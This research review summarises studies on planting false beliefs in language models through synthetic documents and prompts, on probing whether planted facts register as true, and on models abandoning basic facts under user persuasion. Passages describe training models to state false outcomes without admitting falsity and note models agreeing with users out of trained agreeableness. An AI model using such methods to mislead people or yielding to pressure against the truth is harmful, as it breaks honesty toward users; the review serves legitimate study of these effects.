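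Longer reasoning did not reliably help either. In a test, the reasoning model Qwen3-32B switched between the old belief and the new one partway through an answer no more than 10% of the time. In one answer it considered both baking temperatures, acknowledged that 350°F was common advice and settled on 450°F. The model could still recall the old belief, much as people can recall old theories after learning new ones, but it no longer based its answer on that belief.

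*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that a model trained in this way may only be playing a role. Slocum and colleagues have fairly good evidence against this. They trained another model on conversations in which it was told to pretend the false fact was true, and it stopped giving the false answers once they removed the instructions.

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) makes a related comparison using false outcomes of 12 recent events. One set of training data contains instructions to give the false outcome and never admit that it is false. The other describes a world in which the false outcome happened, and states that the model knows this to be true. Models trained on the two sets show different degrees of misaligned behaviour, so training towards the same false answer can teach models different things.

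The planted beliefs still differed from beliefs a person forms by weighing evidence. When Slocum and colleagues began every document with a warning that its contents were false, the models came to believe the more plausible claims anyway. They could recognise the warning when asked whether the documents were trustworthy, but it did little to stop them learning from the text below it.

### Which facts resist

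Slocum and colleagues also compared planted facts with real knowledge inside the network. They trained a probe to separate ordinary true statements from false ones, and it classed most planted facts as true. But it did the same for facts that the model had only read in its prompt and abandoned under pressure, so passing this test is not good evidence of a lasting belief.

In a stricter test, they planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They then trained probes to tell the true facts from the false ones, and tested each probe on a fact left out of its training. The probes missed only the most plausible false facts.

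| Kind of false fact | Example | Under challenge | Stricter probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group | Usually survived | Missed all |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually survived | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Usually survived | Detected |
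| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Often gave way | Detected |

A model may believe a planted fact even when a probe can detect it. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probes may have responded to traces of that style. Slocum and colleagues tried to control for such differences by including planted facts that were true.

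In the gravity example, the retrained model applied the planted belief inconsistently. It used the false law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified the law as false when researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated it. The model may have had two competing accounts of gravity, as a person can, but a person's older theory comes from years of experience, while the model's false one came only from synthetic documents.

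Basic facts may resist retraining because a model's knowledge is connected, and much more depends on the law of gravity than on a golfer's career. They may also resist it because of repetition, since the law of gravity appears far more often in text. Slocum and colleagues found that the probability a model gave to the false answer before training predicted fairly well how firmly the false fact would take hold, but this would be expected under either explanation. Researchers could test which is right by comparing facts that are about equally common in text but differ in how much depends on them, such as the speed of light and the height of Everest.

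Even if the model had fully accepted the false law, it would only have formed a new belief using its old concepts. The formula F = G m₁m₂/r³ uses the same force, masses and distance as Newton's and changes only the power. But under an inverse-cube law, a slight disturbance would send a planet on a circular orbit spiralling towards the sun or away from it, so a model that had revised its whole theory would have to give up Kepler's stable ellipses. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that they studied isolated facts, not connected systems of belief.

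### False facts in the prompt

Training a new copy for every fact is slow, so Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model that would believe whatever they put in a marked place in its prompt. They trained it on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact in the marked place before each document. Then they tested the model, a version of Qwen3-8B, on facts that were not used in training.

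On simple questions, the share of answers that treated the new fact as the model's own knowledge rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. An answer that used the fact but credited the prompt counted as a failure. Before training, the model almost always credited the prompt when it used a new fact, so part of the rise probably reflects a change in what the model says about its sources.

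The model also applied most kinds of false fact to distantly related questions nearly as often as models trained on the particular fact did, but it abandoned them more easily when a user pushed back. Here too, it was easier to teach a model to reason from a premise than to hold on to it.

Sutradhar and Roger used a tool that translates activity in a network's middle layers into words to check whether the trained model still represented a false fact as false. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared often when the original model processed a false fact, but in the trained model they appeared about as rarely as for a true fact. This suggests that the trained model did not internally represent the fact as false, though it does not show what the model would do without the prompt.

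In a further stage, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for using a fact without mentioning the prompt. Its scores rose on several tests, but the model may only have learned to answer as someone who believed the fact would. They caution that training a model on a measure of belief makes that measure harder to trust.

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) reports that training on documents about a false fact can weaken a model's ability to tell real things from fictional ones. Sutradhar and Roger saw this damage in models trained on a single fact but little of it in the model that took its facts from the prompt, which was a clear advantage of the prompt method. Such damage would be an unwarranted change to the model's other beliefs, since a new baking temperature is no reason to think that Hogwarts exists.

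They also trained the model to answer as before when the marked place was empty. A belief that the user can switch on and off is more like a supposition than a change of theory.

### Core beliefs

A connected theory should have some parts that are harder to give up because many other parts depend on them. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) distinguishes this centrality from certainty. Someone may be certain of their telephone number even though little else depends on it, whereas giving up 2 + 2 = 4 would undermine all of counting and measurement.

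Researchers tried to persuade language models to reject five propositions: that Madrid is the capital of Spain, that people landed on the Moon, that evolution is true, that the Earth is not flat and that 2 + 2 = 4. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026. Their arguments contained no evidence against the propositions. They told the model in some conversations that friendship required shared beliefs, and argued in others that the model had only statistics from its training and could not really know anything.

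Some of the newer models resisted longer and rejected arguments that had worked on older ones. But Sokol and colleagues still found conversations in which models abandoned the propositions or suspended judgement, and they conclude that none of the five had the protection expected of a core belief.

The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that the models' statements were not always stable. Sokol and colleagues acknowledge that a successful line of argument does not show how often a model changes its answer, or that it abandons these propositions as easily as a trivial fact. A model may also agree with a user because its training rewarded agreement. Testing what follows from the new claim would help distinguish such agreement from a real change. A model that had really replaced 2 + 2 = 4 with 2 + 2 = 5 should give 6 for 2 + 2 + 1, whereas one that was only agreeing with the user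 might still give 5.

This would also explain why a short conversation got some models to say that the Earth is flat, while training on 40,000 documents did not firmly establish a false law of gravity in Llama. The conversation may have changed only what the models said.

### Training on astronomy from before Copernicus

Copernicus reclassified the Earth as a planet and removed the sun from the planets, which was more than correcting a fact. In *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, De Bernardis (2026) trained two models on astronomy written from a pre-Copernican point of view.

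The first was a small model with 110 million parameters, trained from scratch on 2,851 books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. De Bernardis left out books on science and astronomy and removed passages that mentioned Copernicus, Galileo or the Earth's orbit. De Bernardis trained one version only on these books, and a second on the same books and then on Ptolemy, Aristotle and other writers who put the Earth at the centre.

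Both versions completed 112 sentences in an old-fashioned style, such as one about why planets sometimes seem to move backwards. Each wrote 15 completions per sentence, or 1,680 in total. Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged what position, if any, each completion took.

In 3.3% of its completions, the version trained on astronomy stated outright that the Earth moves, but these statements did not amount to a theory. In one example, it wrote that the whole Earth "moves on its axis" and then equated this motion with a fixed sphere. About 94% of the small models' completions were only partly coherent.

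The version without the astronomy texts made such statements slightly more often, in 4.2% of cases, so they are not evidence that a model reasoned its way from Ptolemy towards Copernicus. Modern knowledge may have leaked in, because the general collection included fairly recent books and a keyword filter cannot catch every indirect reference. Ptolemy and Aristotle also argue against the idea that the Earth moves, and a weak model could repeat the idea without rejecting it. The wording of the prompts mattered too, since direct questions made up a quarter of them but produced about four fifths of all mentions of a moving Earth.

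The astronomy texts also did not make the small model more committed to an Earth-centred view. Earth-centred completions fell from 3.3% to 1.9%, while ambiguous ones rose from 41% to 55%. The model used more phrases such as "it seems" and "according to", which are common in medieval scholarship, so it had picked up the texts' style but not their main conclusion.

### Old language and old positions

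De Bernardis then retrained a much more capable model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the same astronomy texts. The model completed the same 112 sentences five times each before retraining and again at each of two later stages, giving 560 completions each time. A completion counted as premodern if it explained events with mechanisms from older astronomy, such as celestial spheres or epicycles (small circles whose centres move along larger ones).

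| Share of completions | Before | After 500 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premodern explanation | 35.2% | 64.5% | 65.4% |
| Earth at the centre | 8.2% | 14.6% | 15.9% |
| Moving Earth or central sun | 21.4% | 5.0% | 2.7% |

De Bernardis concludes that retraining mainly changed the explanatory language, and that changes in position followed from this. The figures for the Earth-centred view fit this conclusion well. About 24% of premodern completions put the Earth at the centre, both before and after retraining. After 1,000 steps, 65.4% of completions were premodern, and 23.5% of those were Earth-centred. Multiplying these gives 15.4% of all completions, close to the 15.9% observed.

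The same reasoning fails for the sun-centred view. Before retraining, 12.7% of premodern completions described the Earth as moving or the sun as being at the centre. If retraining had not changed that proportion, premodern completions with this view would have made up about 8.3% of all completions (65.4% × 12.7%). In fact, only 2.7% of all completions, premodern or not, expressed it. Retraining therefore also changed the position the model took when it used premodern language, mostly from a sun-centred view to no particular view.

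Some completions changed only in style. When asked to complete a sentence about the sun's yearly path through the zodiac, the retrained model gave the modern explanation, "the motion of the earth", in archaic prose. Qwen had almost certainly learned both modern and medieval astronomy before the experiment, and further training could make it more likely to produce one without removing the other.

Using a model as the judge adds some uncertainty. De Bernardis got similar results with stricter definitions of the labels, but reports no comparison with human judges. One published completion attributes the idea of a sphere revolving round the Earth to common people who know of it only "by hearsay". The judge labelled it Earth-centred, although its tone seems condescending towards the idea. The 560 completions came from only 112 sentences, so they are not 560 independent pieces of evidence.

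The experiment gives good evidence that the model's wording changed, and some evidence that the model became less likely to assert modern beliefs. It does not test whether the model formed new concepts. To test that, researchers could ask the retrained model which bodies are planets, and then whether something true of all planets is true of the sun and of the Earth. They would need to ask in modern English too, because a change that appears only in medieval prose may be part of the style.

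### A model trained on text up to 1913

A model that has never learned the later theory would be a cleaner starting point. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. Most of the text comes from books in Harvard's library. The researchers removed modern additions such as library stamps, web addresses and editors' credits.

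They also had to teach the model to follow instructions without bringing in modern ideas. They restricted its example answers to words from a particular passage written before 1913, plus common function words such as "the" and "this". To check the cutoff, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to descriptions of 2,344 historical events. It assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after 1913 than to those of earlier events, whereas Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, showed little difference.

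These checks matter because leaks are hard to prevent. Another historical model, with a 1930 cutoff, correctly named the man who was American president in 1936. Luo and colleagues do not claim to have removed every leak from their own collection.

TypewriterLM cannot repeat the Copernican experiment because its training books include Copernicus and Newton, but they predate Einstein's general theory of relativity, completed in 1915. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing whether an AI system can independently rediscover a known scientific breakthrough. Rediscovery would be stronger evidence of a new concept than retraining, where the training text supplies the new theory. Like the networks that learned arithmetic without zero, the model would have to go beyond the concepts it was given.

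TypewriterLM is probably too weak to rediscover relativity, which would be far harder than answering the difficult school science questions in ARC-Challenge. It answered 27.9% of those correctly, and guessing would give about 25%. Unfamiliar modern vocabulary may explain part of the low score.

A more realistic use for the model would be to retrain it on later physics in stages, and test it at each stage on problems that the new texts do not discuss. Newton treated gravity as a force, whereas in general relativity a falling object follows the straightest available path through curved spacetime. A model that had only learned new wording would write about curvature but still explain falling as the result of a pull. If its concept of gravity had changed, it should be able to explain, without mentioning a pull, why someone in free fall feels no weight.
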